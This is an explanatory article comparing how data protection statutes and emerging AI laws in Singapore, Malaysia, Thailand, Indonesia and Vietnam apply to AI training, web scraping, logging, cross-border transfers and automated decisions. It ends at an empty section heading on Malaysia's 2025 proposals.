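# Data protection law and AI in Southeast Asia: Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Vietnam

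## How data protection law reaches an AI system

Data protection law governs how organisations collect, use, store and share information about people. Its central ideas were developed for customer databases, personnel files and marketing lists, decades before today's commercial AI systems. In Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Vietnam, it is the main binding law that applies when a company trains an AI model on people's records or lets a model make decisions about them. By December 2026, only Vietnam had a general AI statute in force. The other four countries govern AI through their data statutes, rules for particular sectors, and official guidance that carries no penalty of its own.

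The data statutes apply to the processing of personal data, not to AI models as such. Personal data is information about an identified or identifiable person, and processing covers nearly everything an organisation can do with it, from collection to deletion. A chatbot that helps people write cover letters therefore falls under the statutes from the first message, while a system that predicts wear on turbine blades can fall outside them entirely, even if it is dangerous.

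Stricter rules apply to sensitive data, and each statute has its own list of what counts. Malaysia's list covers health, political opinions, religious beliefs, offences and biometric data. The Malaysian statute bars processing such data unless a listed condition holds, such as explicit consent or a medical purpose, according to Rajah & Tann Asia's *Launch of Personal Data Protection Guideline for Automated Decision-Making and Profiling*, a law-firm network's summary of guidance from the Malaysian regulator.

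### From collection to decision

Suppose a recruitment company wants to use the CVs in its files to build a system that ranks job applicants. The company needs a lawful basis, meaning a legal ground for using personal data, to collect or use those CVs. All five statutes recognise consent. The other grounds vary by country, but performance of a contract and compliance with a legal duty are common. The company must normally also tell applicants what it collects and why. If it scraped profiles from the web instead, it would have had no dealings with the people concerned and no obvious moment to inform them or ask for their consent.

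Training raises a question of purpose limitation, the rule that an organisation may use data only for the purposes for which it collected them, or for purposes close enough to those. The applicants sent their CVs to get a job, and it is unclear whether teaching a model to rank other people is part of that purpose. Training is also in tension with data minimisation, the rule that an organisation should use no more data than its purpose needs, because models usually work better when trained on more data. Deleting the CVs afterwards may not be enough, because large models can memorise and reproduce fragments of their training text.

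Rajah & Tann Asia reports that under the Malaysian guideline, a person can withdraw consent by written notice. The company must then stop processing that person's data, including for profiling, which is automated processing that evaluates or predicts a person's traits or behaviour. A company that uses AI to rank job applicants can simply take the person off the list. It is much less clear what the company should do about a model already trained on the person's CV, short of retraining it without that CV.

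Few companies train a model from scratch. The recruiter would more likely fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further on a smaller set of its own data. Several organisations are then involved, and the legal duties of each depend on whether it is a controller or a processor. A controller decides why and how personal data are processed. A processor, which Singapore calls a data intermediary, handles data on a controller's behalf. The recruiter is the controller of its CVs, and the developer of the original model was the controller of any personal data used to train it. A cloud company that only runs the fine-tuning on the recruiter's instructions is a processor. If it keeps the CVs to improve its own products, it becomes a controller for that use, because it is then deciding why the data are processed.

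AI laws use different labels from the "controller" and "processor" of data protection law. Thailand's draft AI act would apply to developers, providers, deployers and platform operators, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026). A deployer will often be a controller, but a developer might be a controller, a processor or, if it never handles personal data, neither.

When a recruiter pastes a CV into a prompt and the model runs on a server in another country, the company is making a cross-border transfer, which means sending personal data abroad or making them accessible there. Staff may not think of this as an export, but the company must establish whether the statute permits transfers to that country and on what condition, such as comparable protection at the destination, a contract with the recipient or the applicant's consent. Some regimes also require a transfer impact assessment,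 a written analysis of one transfer and the protection at its destination.

The system also keeps a log of its inputs, outputs and actions. For the recruiter, this is a second collection of personal data, and often a more revealing one, because it holds the model's assessments and the staff's comments as well as the CVs. Data protection law requires an organisation to keep data no longer than its purpose requires, while safety rules tend to set a minimum retention period. Tilleke & Gibbins' *Thailand Releases New Draft Artificial Intelligence Act* (2026) describes a duty on organisations that deploy high-risk systems to keep operational logs for at least six months. A company can comply with both because meeting a legal duty is itself a purpose for keeping records. But that purpose also limits how the company may use them. Storing conversations for six months to investigate accidents does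 not give it a right to train on them.

People will read some of those logs to check quality or look for abuse, and reading them is also processing. The company has to determine who may read the logs, whether applicants know that someone might, and where the readers are. If a contractor in Manila opens a log stored in Singapore, the data have become accessible abroad even though the file has not moved.

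The last point at which data protection law reaches an AI system is the decision. An automated decision is one that a system makes about a person without meaningful human involvement. The Malaysian guideline treats a decision as automated even where a person takes part, if that person only enters the data and the system does the rest. A recruiter who approves three hundred rankings in an hour is a harder case, because it is doubtful that the recruiter is deciding anything.

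The guideline applies only where the outcome may have legal effects, such as ending a contract, or may significantly affect the person. Rajah & Tann Asia lists credit, health services, jobs, prices, university places and reputation as examples, so rejecting an applicant would qualify. Automated decisions can also trigger an impact assessment, a written analysis of a processing activity's risks, made before or soon after the activity starts.

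### The European yardstick

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, is a useful benchmark for the five regimes. It binds a company in these countries only if the company has an establishment in the EU, offers goods or services to people there or monitors their behaviour there. It lets personal data leave the EU if the European Commission has found the destination's protection adequate, if the exporter supplies safeguards such as the Commission's standard contractual clauses, or, failing both, in narrow cases such as explicit consent. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person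 has explicitly consented. A controller that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Other articles entitle people to meaningful information about the logic of such decisions.

### Notice, explanation and review

Officials and companies use "transparency" to mean several different things, and the differences would matter to a rejected applicant. The most basic is notice that a system is in use, such as a company telling her that software ranks applications. The company can do that without knowing how the software works.

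An explanation of the system's logic goes further and describes in general terms what information goes in, what counts for or against an applicant and what the scores lead to. Every applicant gets the same text. An explanation of one decision gives the reasons for that applicant's result, for instance that the system marked her down for a gap in employment. Such reasons are hard to give honestly when the system is a large neural network. Antara News' *AI Roadmap designed for 5-year period to track tech change* (2026) reports that Indonesia's deputy communications minister, Nezar Patria, called generative AI a source of consequences unexpected "even for its own developers". A model will readily produce a reason when asked, but that reason may have little to do with how it reached the result.

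Human review is a remedy and need not involve any explanation. A person with authority to change the automated decision reconsiders it.

A company can provide one of these and withhold the rest. Under the Malaysian guideline, a written notice may describe the types of automated decisions, the reasons for them and their possible consequences, and the company need not disclose trade secrets. The applicant then has notice and some of the general logic, but she may still not learn why the decision went against her. The guideline also encourages companies to appoint trained, competent staff to review their use of AI, but this does not by itself entitle her to have one of them reconsider her application.

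Indonesia's government plans to use AI to decide which low-income households receive cash transfers. *Consolidation Without Completion* (Noer and Putra, 2026) cites Australia's Robodebt scheme as a warning. Robodebt averaged people's incomes to calculate welfare overpayments, and sent false debt notices to people whose working hours varied. The calculation would have been easy to explain, but people needed it reviewed, and the paper says the system lacked human oversight.

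### Which rules bind

A legislature passes a statute, and regulators or courts can punish a breach of it. A statute can also empower a government or regulator to make binding subsidiary rules, such as royal decrees in Thailand or government decrees in Vietnam. These rules can contain much of the law's substance. Under the Thai draft AI act, for example, a later royal decree would determine which systems are high-risk, so a company could not tell from the act alone whether the heavier duties applied to it.

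Lawyers call regulators' guidelines and voluntary frameworks soft law. A guideline sets out how the regulator interprets the statute and carries no penalty of its own. A voluntary framework, such as Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework, describes good practice that organisations may choose to follow.

A guideline still gains force when the regulator uses it to interpret the statute. Malaysia's Personal Data Protection Act has no specific provision on automated decisions, but it requires controllers to give people a written notice about the processing of their data. Under the guideline, that duty includes telling people about automated decisions and profiling. If a lender leaves these out of its notice, the authorities cannot prosecute it for ignoring the guideline, but they can allege that the notice breached the Act's Notice and Choice Principle, which is an offence. The lender would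 then have to persuade a court that the regulator had misread the Act, and most companies would rather amend the notice.

This works only where the statute contains a relevant duty to interpret. The same guideline advises companies not to make AI the sole factor in a decision about a person. Rajah & Tann Asia describes this as a practice companies "may wish to consider" and doesn't tie it to any duty in the Act. Failing to follow that advice is much weaker ground for a prosecution than a defective notice.

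Binding rules can also demand little. Indonesia's government wants to move its AI ethics rules from a non-binding 2023 circular letter into a presidential regulation, but Noer and Putra describe the draft as relying mostly on self-assessment and voluntary compliance. The Thai draft, by contrast, would give companies some incentive to follow voluntary codes without imposing a penalty. Tilleke & Gibbins note that it would let the government favour companies that follow self-regulatory codes when choosing which ones to support with investment promotion.

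### Safety requirements

Four kinds of safety requirement matter for the five countries: testing, logging, incident reporting and human oversight. Data protection law affects all four, although it was not designed for any of them.

Testing means running a system, before or during use, to find out how it fails. A company could complete an impact assessment without running the system. This matters because a system can handle data correctly and still make mistakes. Nezar Patria's examples in Antara News' *Indonesia urges strict AI risk mitigation in finance, healthcare* (2026) include a faulty diagnosis and an error by a bank's AI agent with authority to act.

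Logging means keeping records detailed enough to reconstruct what a system did. Incident reporting means telling an authority when a system causes or nearly causes harm. Data statutes commonly impose a narrower duty to give notice of a data breach, in which personal data are leaked, lost or obtained by someone who shouldn't have them. According to Xinhua's *Malaysia considering measures, response mechanism for high-risk AI, says official* (2026), Malaysia's planned AI Governance Bill would create a mechanism for reporting AI incidents, and the digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, told parliament that the government also wants response mechanisms for risks such as children's emotional dependence on chatbots. Such dependence can develop without a data breach.

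Human oversight means that people with the competence and authority to intervene supervise a system while it operates. Human review examines a single decision after the system has made it. Reading a system's logs does not count as oversight if the reader has no power to stop the system. The Thai draft would require "meaningful human control" of high-risk systems and capable staff to oversee them.

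### Where the five countries stood in December 2026

Vietnam enacted its AI Law on 10 December 2025, and it took effect on 1 March 2026. Le and Do, in *Vietnam's first standalone AI Law*, count human control over AI decisions among the law's founding principles. Rajah & Tann Asia's *Thailand’s Proposed AI Law* (2026) identifies Vietnam as the first country in Southeast Asia with dedicated AI legislation.

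Thailand's Electronic Transactions Development Agency published its draft act in July 2026 and took comments until 14 August. The agency then had to revise the text and win cabinet approval in principle before the ordinary legislative process could begin. Rajah & Tann Asia estimated the remaining time at six to twenty-four months.

In Malaysia, Gobind expected to table the AI Governance Bill by the first quarter of 2027, according to The Star's *AI Governance Bill expected to be tabled in Parliament by Q1 2027* (2026). In October, The Star's *Gobind* (2026) reported that the bill would introduce testing and human oversight for high-risk systems.

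Indonesia has been close to issuing its AI rules for some time. Juwita (2026), in *Govt under pressure from US Big Tech as AI rules near launch*, reported in June that the communications ministry had sent the State Secretariat drafts of two presidential regulations, one on AI ethics and one on a national AI roadmap. At the end of October, Antara News reported that the government was still working on both and was relying in the meantime on existing laws, including the data protection statute. Singapore has no general AI statute and uses voluntary frameworks.

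| Country | Main data statute | Date in force | Regulator | AI law in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Personal Data Protection Act 2012 | 2 July 2014 (main data protection rules) | Personal Data Protection Commission | No general AI statute; voluntary frameworks |
| Malaysia | Personal Data Protection Act 2010 | 15 November 2013 | Personal Data Protection Commissioner | AI Governance Bill in preparation; tabling expected by early 2027 |
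| Thailand | Personal Data Protection Act 2019 | 1 June 2022 (main duties) | Personal Data Protection Committee | Draft act; public consultation closed 14 August 2026 |
| Indonesia | Law 27 of 2022 on Personal Data Protection | 17 October 2022, with two years to comply | Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs; the statute provides for a separate agency | Two draft presidential regulations, still pending at the end of October |
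| Vietnam | Personal Data Protection Law 2025 | 1 January 2026 | Ministry of Public Security | AI Law in force since 1 March 2026 |

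## Singapore: training on personal data without consent

Section 13 of Singapore's Personal Data Protection Act 2012 (PDPA) requires an organisation (the Act's term for a controller) to obtain people's consent before it collects, uses or discloses their data, and section 20 requires it to tell them why it wants the data. The Act then lists exceptions, some of which may let a company train AI on a large customer database without asking anyone. The recruiter with its files of CVs is close to an example from the Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC), which lists internal systems that make a first match between candidates and vacancies among the projects that could go ahead without consent.

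PDPC's *Advisory Guidelines on Use of Personal Data in AI Recommendation and Decision Systems* (2024) cover systems that use machine learning to recommend, predict or decide. A second set of guidelines covers generative AI. PDPC published a draft on 2 June 2026, took comments until 1 July, and issued the final version on 20 July (PDPC, 2026). Both sets interpret binding duties in the PDPA but are not binding themselves.

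### A recommender, a hospital study and a web scrape

An online shop that wants to train a recommender on its purchase records would look first to the business improvement exception. This lets an organisation use personal data without consent if it collected the data in accordance with the Act and will use them for a listed purpose. The listed purposes are improving or developing products, improving or developing operations, learning how customers behave, and choosing and personalising products for them, and a recommender fits easily within these.

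The shop must also meet two conditions. It must be unable, within reason, to achieve its purpose without data in individually identifiable form, and a reasonable person must consider the use appropriate in the circumstances. PDPC's list of relevant considerations makes the first condition easier to meet than its wording suggests. A recommender has to link a customer's tent purchase in March to her browsing for stoves in April, but it doesn't need her name. The shop may nevertheless take into account whether an alternative to personal data would be cost-effective, what is common practice in its industry, and whether the new feature would make it more competitive. If anonymisation is expensive and rare in its industry, the shop has a reasonable argument that it meets the condition.

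The PDPC gives social media recommendation engines as an example of the exception, so the shop can probably rely on it. The PDPC's examples also include a system that automatically assigns jobs to platform workers. A bad allocation of deliveries can cost a rider part of a week's income, while a bad product recommendation costs the customer nothing. The exception has no separate rule for job allocation, so only the reasonable-person condition distinguishes the two cases.

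The exception also covers testing. A developer may need data on race or religion to check whether its training set represents each group properly, and PDPC accepts that using personal data for this is generally industry best practice. There is a good argument for not requiring consent here, because everyone who declined would be missing from the test.

Companies in the same group may share data under the business improvement exception, provided a contract or binding corporate rules require the recipient to safeguard the data. A different exception covers research with an unrelated company. For example, a private hospital might want to train a model on ten years of scans and outcomes to predict which patients will respond to a cancer drug. The hospital has no product planned, and PDPC describes the research exception as suited to commercial research without a product development roadmap. The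 hospital must need the data in identifiable form, which it does if it has to link each scan to the same patient's later history. The use must also have a clear public benefit, and PDPC mentions precision medicine as a field that offers one. The hospital may publish the results only in a form that identifies nobody, and it may not use them to make any decision that affects a patient whose data it used.

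That last condition is hard to apply when a doctor uses the model to treat a patient whose scans helped train it. On a narrow reading, the condition only stops the hospital from acting on what the study revealed about that patient personally. On a wide reading, the hospital cannot use the model on any of the study's former subjects, who are some of the people most likely to need it. The guidelines do not specify which reading applies. A hospital that plans to use the model on its own patients would be safer asking for consent, or arguing that the work has become business improvement.

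If the hospital wants to give the records to a start-up for joint research, it must also judge that asking for consent would be impracticable. That is plausible for thousands of patients discharged years ago but hard to defend for those who come in every week. The hospital must also check the health sector's own rules, which the PDPA does not override, as PDPC's *Response to Feedback on Public Consultation on Proposed Advisory Guidelines* (2024) points out. It could avoid handing over the records by using federated learning, in which each participant trains the model on its own data and shares only the resulting changes to the model. PDPC published a guide to this technique alongside the generative AI guidelines, according to *Singapore launches AI training data guidelines, expands PETs resources* (White, 2026), a report for the IAPP, the privacy profession's association.

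A developer that scrapes the web has no customer records to use for business improvement, but it can turn to the exception for publicly available data. According to *Singapore* (2026), an account of the draft by the law-firm network Drew Network Asia, these are data that are generally available to the public and accessible "with few or no restrictions". Most of the argument in 2026 was about how many restrictions this definition allows.

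PDPC uses the term "digital barrier" for a technical or financial measure that meaningfully restricts access, such as a paywall, a sign-up form, a password or a tool that blocks bots. A barrier does not by itself make data private. The developer has to consider why the barrier is there, whom it keeps out, how many steps it takes to get past it, how complicated those steps are, and whether the same data are open elsewhere.

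A public blog that names its author clearly counts as publicly available. A forum with two million members that asks newcomers for an email address probably does too, because anyone can join. In the draft, PDPC gave large open forums as an example of publicly available data, along with news sites that allow a few free articles and official registers that charge a fee. A parents' group whose administrator approves each member should not count, since only approved members can read it. But if someone has copied the group's messages to an open site, that is a factor in the developer's favour, and a mother's posts about her child's illness might become available for training because a stranger reposted them. Her remaining protection would be the Act's general requirement that a reasonable person would consider the use appropriate.

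White describes the final guidelines more strictly, as allowing no digital barriers at all. This is probably a simplification, because Stephenson Harwood's *Singapore's PDPC issues new advisory guidance on use of personal data* (2026) and two other law firms' summaries describe the case-by-case test as part of the final text.

Also in the draft, PDPC considered it best practice for a developer to notify the organisation behind a barrier before scraping, according to the *Brief on Proposed Advisory Guidelines on Use of Personal Data* (2026) from DSCI, an Indian data protection body. The organisation could then allow access, refuse it and strengthen the barrier, or take an unresolved dispute to PDPC. BSA (2026), the business software industry's trade association, objected that the website would in effect be deciding whether a legal exception applied. ACT's *Comments of the Association for Competitive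 Technology* (2026) objected that a small company drawing on many sources could not write to them all.

The law firms' summaries of the final version describe a written record and do not mention the notice. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *PDPC issues Advisory Guidelines on Use of Personal Data in Generative AI* (2026) explains that where it is reasonably arguable that data behind a barrier are not public, a developer that goes ahead must write down its reasoning and produce it if PDPC asks. This is much easier for developers, because a website that received a notice could have objected before the scraping began, whereas a written record stays in the developer's files until PDPC has reason to ask for it.

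PDPC advises people who do not want their data scraped to put up appropriate barriers. That advice is of limited use to a person who appears on someone else's website, and even to the website's owner, because data behind a paywall that exists to make money may still be publicly available.

### The 2024 guidelines from development to procurement

The exceptions to consent determine whether a company may use personal data without it. PDPC's 2024 guidelines cover each stage of an AI system's life, and for each they describe a few duties and give much more advice.

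During development, the binding duty is to protect the data with reasonable security. PDPC expects a development environment to meet standards similar to those for any other system that handles personal data. It encourages developers to use no more data than they need and to replace names with codes where they can. It also encourages anonymisation, but concedes that this may make the model less accurate. Anonymised data falls outside the Act once there is no serious possibility of re-identification. A developer that prefers identifiable data should record its reasons and have suitably senior managers make the decision. It should also assess the risk of attacks such as model inversion, in which an outsider probes a finished model to recover information about its training data.

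Once the system deals with the public, the company must tell people its purpose for collecting and using their data, and needs their consent unless an exception applies. PDPC encourages the company to explain which function of the product needs the data, what types of data it uses, how they are relevant to that function, and which features of the data are most likely to influence the result. In one PDPC example, a video service tells users that it analyses their browsing and viewing, lets them decline, and links to a useful explanation of the system's logic, namely that the topics of videos watched to the end count most.

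PDPC's example of a bank that uses AI to score credit card applications involves less disclosure. The bank writes a policy document about the data it collects and how the AI processes them, and gives it to applicants who request it. PDPC cites its 2021 decision about HSBC, in which it found that HSBC had met its duties by providing information on how it used personal data and AI in credit assessments. An applicant can thus learn how the bank assesses people in general without learning why it rejected her. The company may also leave out detail to protect trade secrets or the system's security, and recording that choice internally is good practice but not required.

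PDPC treats human oversight even more lightly. Where outcomes have a higher impact on people, companies "may wish to consider" whether it would be useful to tell the public how they have arranged this oversight. The suggestion does not require companies to have human oversight.

The last part of the guidelines is about procurement and covers only suppliers that build bespoke or fully customisable systems. Such a supplier is a data intermediary when it processes its client's data. It must secure the data, stop keeping them when they are no longer needed, and report breaches to the client. PDPC also recommends that it label the training data and keep a provenance record showing where the data came from and how the supplier changed them. Some respondents to the 2023 consultation complained that these practices were unrelated to a supplier's legal duties. PDPC replied that such records help to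 identify and manage breaches. The client remains primarily responsible for making sure the system complies.

| Stage | What the PDPA requires | What the 2024 guidelines leave voluntary |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Consent or an exception; reasonable security for the data | Anonymisation; impact assessments; a record of why identifiable data were necessary |
| Deployment | Consent and notice of purpose, unless an exception applies; policies on data protection, with information about them on request | Naming the most influential features of the data; publishing policies unprompted; describing human oversight |
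| Procurement | The client answers for compliance; the supplier secures the data and reports breaches to the client | Provenance records; training for the client's staff; building explanations into the system |

### Customers' data and generative AI

The 2026 guidelines build on the earlier set, which hardly covered companies' use of what their users write, say and upload to train general-purpose models. Lee (2026) reported in The Straits Times, in *Singapore proposes mandatory notification when firms use personal data for AI training*, that the PDPC worried a company might use such data to train models for unforeseen services, such as financial profiling, and that a model might expose sensitive details to third parties.

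The PDPC now requires a company that relies on consent to train or fine-tune a generative model to state that AI development is among its purposes. A privacy policy that mentions "new product development" is no longer enough. Lee gives the example of a company building a text-to-speech feature, which should tell users that their recordings will train the model and help it recognise speech patterns. According to Stephenson Harwood, a company that previously obtained consent for something materially different needs fresh consent.

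The final version is somewhat less strict than the draft. According to Drew Network Asia, a notice under the draft had to include at least four things: the functions of the model, the types of data, how the company would use them in training, and how to decline or withdraw. In the final text, PDPC encourages companies to include these as far as practicable (Baker McKenzie, 2026), but people must still be able to understand the first three from the notice. The change seems to weaken the requirement to explain how to decline or withdraw the most. PDPC does not insist on a template, as long as the notice makes meaningful consent possible (Rajah & Tann Asia, 2026).

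Lee had noted in July that the draft left it unclear whether a bank or a social media platform could turn away customers who refused consent to training. Under the final guidelines, a company may not make that consent a condition of its service beyond what is reasonable for providing the service. A translation app, for example, could hardly require customers to let it train on their letters, since it can translate them without doing so. Lee also asked whether users must actively agree or whether a chance to opt out is enough. The law firms' accounts give a less clear answer to this, but they mention an accessible opt-out as one way to let people decline, which suggests that PDPC will tolerate opt-outs at least sometimes.

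The new notice is mandatory only for companies that rely on consent. Baker McKenzie stresses that a company should first consider whether it has deemed consent (consent that the Act infers from the circumstances) or can use an exception. For example, if the online shop wants to fine-tune a support chatbot on its customers' old messages, it need not send them the new notice if this falls under the business improvement exception. Under the 2024 guidelines, a company does not generally have to disclose that it is relying on an exception. It must do so when it relies on "legitimate interests", an exception that suits fraud detection and requires the company to show that the benefit outweighs any adverse effect.

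The most important question about the new notice is therefore how far business improvement extends in generative AI. BSA asked PDPC for guidance and examples on this. It also complained that the draft applied to "large-scale" training without defining the term. Baker McKenzie's summary of the final version explains the term as covering activities that develop or modify a model's parameters or underlying capabilities. Practically any fine-tuning does that, so "large-scale" excludes very little under this definition.

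### Who answers for a deployed system

If an insurer buys a claims assistant from a software company that built it on a large AI laboratory's model, the PDPC calls the laboratory the model provider, the software company the system provider and the insurer the system deployer. The insurer bears primary responsibility. It has to specify what it wants the assistant for and how much personal data that requires, even though the assistant could use the data for many other purposes.

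The insurer also has to protect the new data that the assistant generates. Drew Network Asia's account of the draft lists prompts, outputs and records of what an AI agent or its tools did, which together are roughly the system's log. The insurer should teach its staff what they may type into the assistant. Under the PDPA, it must stop keeping documents that contain personal data once they no longer serve their purpose and it has no legal or business need for them. This rule sets no fixed period for keeping a log, and the insurer can easily find a business need to keep one.

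Like the recruiter's cloud company, the laboratory has only duties of security and retention when it acts as a data intermediary. If it keeps the insurer's prompts to train its next model, it takes on every duty under the Act. The same applies to the software company, and any of them may hold several roles at once.

ACT, speaking for small companies, pointed out that this arrangement makes deployers responsible for systems whose inner workings they cannot inspect. PDPC expects deployers to obtain enough information about their suppliers' safeguards before buying, but it mostly just encourages suppliers to provide it. A large insurer can require disclosure in its contract, while a dental practice will have to accept whatever information the supplier offers. BSA, whose members include many of the suppliers, wanted PDPC to accept published datasheets and standard contract terms as sufficient.

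Section 26 of the PDPA allows an organisation to transfer personal data abroad only if the data will receive protection comparable to the Act's own. This duty is separate from consent, so an organisation that may train on its records without asking anyone must still establish where the training will happen and what protects the data there. A contract with the recipient or certification can provide that protection. PDPC's draft suggested that model providers publish their policies on where they store data and for how long, which would help deployers tell whether they are transferring data abroad.

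### What a person can ask for afterwards

People can ask to see and correct their personal data under sections 21, 22 and 22A of the PDPA, even after the data have been used in a generative model. If a chatbot gives the wrong employer for a woman because of an entry in a retrieval database, a store of documents that the system consults when it answers, the company can edit the entry, and PDPC expects it to do so where reasonable. The company can't correct the error this way if the model learned it in training, because there is no entry to edit.

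For that harder case, PDPC expects companies to remove wrong data from the training set before the next training run and to filter the model's outputs in the meantime. It also expects them to follow developments in machine unlearning, which covers techniques for removing particular information from a trained model, and to adopt it as it matures. So the woman's correction might take effect with the next version of the model. A company may refuse her access if the burden of providing it would be unreasonable or disproportionate to her interest, and may refuse a correction if it has reasonable grounds.

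BSA wanted PDPC to go further and confirm that these duties end if a company has deleted or pseudonymised the data before or during training. According to Stephenson Harwood, the final text holds companies to their obligations even when compliance is technically difficult, but PDPC expects only reasonable steps. A supplier acting as a data intermediary does not have to answer such requests itself and may pass them to its client.

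The PDPA, unlike the GDPR, gives people no right to refuse an automated decision or to have one explained. A woman rejected by a bank's model can ask for her data and the policy document, and she can have a wrong income figure corrected. But if every figure is right and she thinks the decision was wrong, the Act does not oblige the bank to have anyone review it.

### Safety frameworks and tests

Singapore addresses safety mainly through voluntary frameworks and tools. The 2024 guidelines refer companies to the Model AI Governance Framework for advice on dealing with customers and other affected people. They also refer companies to AI Verify, a set of technical tests and process checks, for evidence about how a system performs.

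The guidelines describe how a company can use the results. Explainability tests identify the features of the data most likely to influence an outcome, which a good notice should include. Fairness tests show how outcomes differ between demographic groups. Robustness tests examine how the system handles unexpected or hostile input, and the process checks cover security, accountability and human oversight. Before the bank tells applicants that people supervise its credit model, it can use AI Verify to check that claim. PDPC adds that companies should make improvements where possible. It does not require the bank to run the tests or publish a bad result, and it sets no minimum score for putting a system on the market.

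The draft generative AI guidelines refer deployers of AI agents to the Infocomm Media Development Authority's (IMDA) Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI. An agent plans and acts over several steps, with little human intervention unless the company requires it. PDPC warned in the draft that this can worsen risks to personal data, and told deployers to weigh privacy against usefulness when deciding what an agent may do. ACT welcomed the draft's mention of escalation protocols, under which an agent hands complex or risky tasks to a person, but wanted them to remain proportionate to the risk rather than uniformly required. It also thought more guidance was needed on problems such as agents that keep information about users for months and agents that pass personal data to other companies' tools.

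IDM's *Singapore Clarifies When AI Can Scrape Personal Data* (2026) reported that a transparency framework for generative AI chatbots, which is voluntary like the generative AI guidelines, was introduced at the same data festival where PDPC launched those guidelines.

### Flexibility and who can enforce it

The case for governing AI through advisory guidelines is partly about speed. PDPC took its generative AI guidelines from draft to final text in 48 days, including comments from 40 organisations, which is faster than legislatures work. ACT argued that detailed rules written for today's agents would soon be out of date, and praised PDPC for explaining existing duties instead of creating a new regime that small developers would struggle to afford. Requiring everyone's consent would also make some useful work nearly impossible. BSA gives the example of software that learns to detect cyberattacks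 from network traffic, which incidentally contains personal data. The operator cannot ask everyone whose data pass through the network for consent, and the software helps protect those people too.

Rajah & Tann Asia expects the guidelines to play a key role when PDPC assesses whether a company has breached the Act. That is plausible for the AI-specific notice, because the Act requires consent and PDPC has now said what it considers insufficient to obtain it. A company that trains on its users' voices under a vague privacy policy, with no exception to rely on, runs a real risk of being found in breach.

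The objection is that the people affected can enforce very little themselves. PDPC investigates complaints, but a company does not commit a breach by omitting a practice that the guidelines only encourage. A person is also unlikely to complain if a company trains on her records under the business improvement exception without telling her.

During PDPC's 2023 consultation, which drew seven responses, one respondent warned that companies would blame their algorithms for bad outcomes and asked for a general rule making organisations fully responsible for the decisions and outputs of their AI systems. PDPC declined, saying that liability beyond data protection lies outside the PDPA. In April 2024 it issued an addendum with further replies, after feedback that its closing note had not sufficiently addressed some responses (PDPC, *Public Consultation for the Proposed Advisory Guidelines on Use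 of Personal Data*, 2023).

PDPC was probably right legally, since a regulator cannot add a liability rule to a data statute through guidance. But this also limits what guidance can do for a rejected applicant. The arguments for flexibility are strong for matters that change with the technology, such as how to test a model or remove a fact from it, but much weaker for a right to have a person reconsider a refused loan. That right would not become outdated when a new kind of model appears, and Parliament could restrict it to decisions with serious effects, which would address most of ACT's concern about the cost to small companies.

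## Malaysia: guidelines on automated decisions under an older statute

In March 2025, Malaysia's Personal Data Protection Commissioner proposed giving people the right to refuse a decision based solely on automated processing, and the right to ask for a human to review it. Singapore's Act lacks these rights. The Commissioner proposed them in a draft guideline because Malaysia's Personal Data Protection Act 2010 has no specific provision on automated decisions. The final guideline came out on 30 April 2026, and four law firms' summaries of it list neither right.

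### The Act and its 2024 amendment

The Act covers personal data in commercial transactions, and section 3 excludes the federal and state governments. A bank that uses AI to score loan applicants must therefore comply, but a ministry that uses the same software to choose who receives a housing subsidy does not have to.

The exclusion also matters to companies, because public bodies ask them for data. Chambers' *Data Protection & Privacy 2026* (2026), a guide for practitioners, describes a dispute in which the head of the tax authority demanded the data of every member of the loyalty programme run by Genting, a casino operator. Genting refused, and the High Court ruled that the Act does not allow such blanket demands. The Court of Appeal overturned the ruling because Genting had applied too late. The law therefore remains unsettled on how much customer data a public body can collect from companies.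 The Act does not govern what the public body does with the data after collecting it.

Companies in Malaysia have fewer ways to train a model without consent than those in Singapore. Section 6 requires consent unless an exemption applies, and the Act has nothing like Singapore's business improvement exception. It does exempt research and statistics from the rules on consent and notice, provided the company uses the data for nothing else and the results don't identify anyone. A retailer could use this exemption to study which customers return goods. If it then used the resulting model to decide whose returns to refuse, it would have to argue that this was not a further use of the data.

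Parliament amended the Act in 2024, and the changes took effect in stages between January and June 2025. Controllers and processors must now appoint a data protection officer to oversee their compliance. The amendments also added biometric data to the list of sensitive data, so a gym that admits members by face recognition generally needs their explicit consent, such as a signature or a ticked box.

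The amendment also requires controllers to notify the Commissioner within 72 hours if a data breach affects more than 1,000 people or is likely to cause significant harm, such as financial loss. If significant harm is likely, they must also tell the people affected within seven days of notifying the Commissioner. For example, a company whose chatbot exposes 1,200 customers' conversations to strangers must notify the Commissioner.

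A breach of the Act's data protection principles carries a fine of up to RM1 million, up to three years in prison, or both. Enforcement has been much milder. According to Chambers, 33 controllers paid a compound (a sum that settles an offence without a trial) between 2017 and 2025, and eight cases went to court. The largest compound on public record was RM108,000. In a case reported in 2023, the Court of Appeal held that people cannot sue for a breach themselves and must complain to the Commissioner instead.

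### Sending data abroad

Section 129 used to provide for a list of approved countries. The 2024 amendment removed the list, and companies must now satisfy one of several conditions to transfer data abroad (Salva 2025, *Personal Data Protection (Amendment) Act 2024*). According to *Cross Border Personal Data Transfer Guidelines Launched*, a note by the law firm Skrine, a company may transfer data to a country whose law is substantially similar to the Act or that ensures a comparable level of protection. Other grounds include the person's consent.

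The Commissioner issued a guideline on these conditions on 29 April 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *Personal Data Protection Department published guidelines on cross-border personal data transfer* lists binding corporate rules, recognised certification and standard contractual clauses among the transfer mechanisms. The guideline also covers transfer impact assessments and the records a company should keep to show that it complied.

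The new test puts more work on companies than an approved list, which would only have required them to look up the country. A company that sends customers' messages to a hosted model has to find out where the provider runs the model and then assess that country's law, or use a contract or consent instead. That is difficult if the provider moves requests between data centres in several countries.

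The government does not seem to want stricter limits on data transfers in general. Astro Awani's *RUU Tadbir Urus AI tangani risiko autonomi, penyalahgunaan identiti*, a report from October 2026, quotes the digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, as favouring controls proportionate to the risk while keeping Malaysia open to trade and cross-border cooperation. The government plans a "sovereign AI cloud" for the country's strategic information.

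### The 2025 proposals and the final guideline

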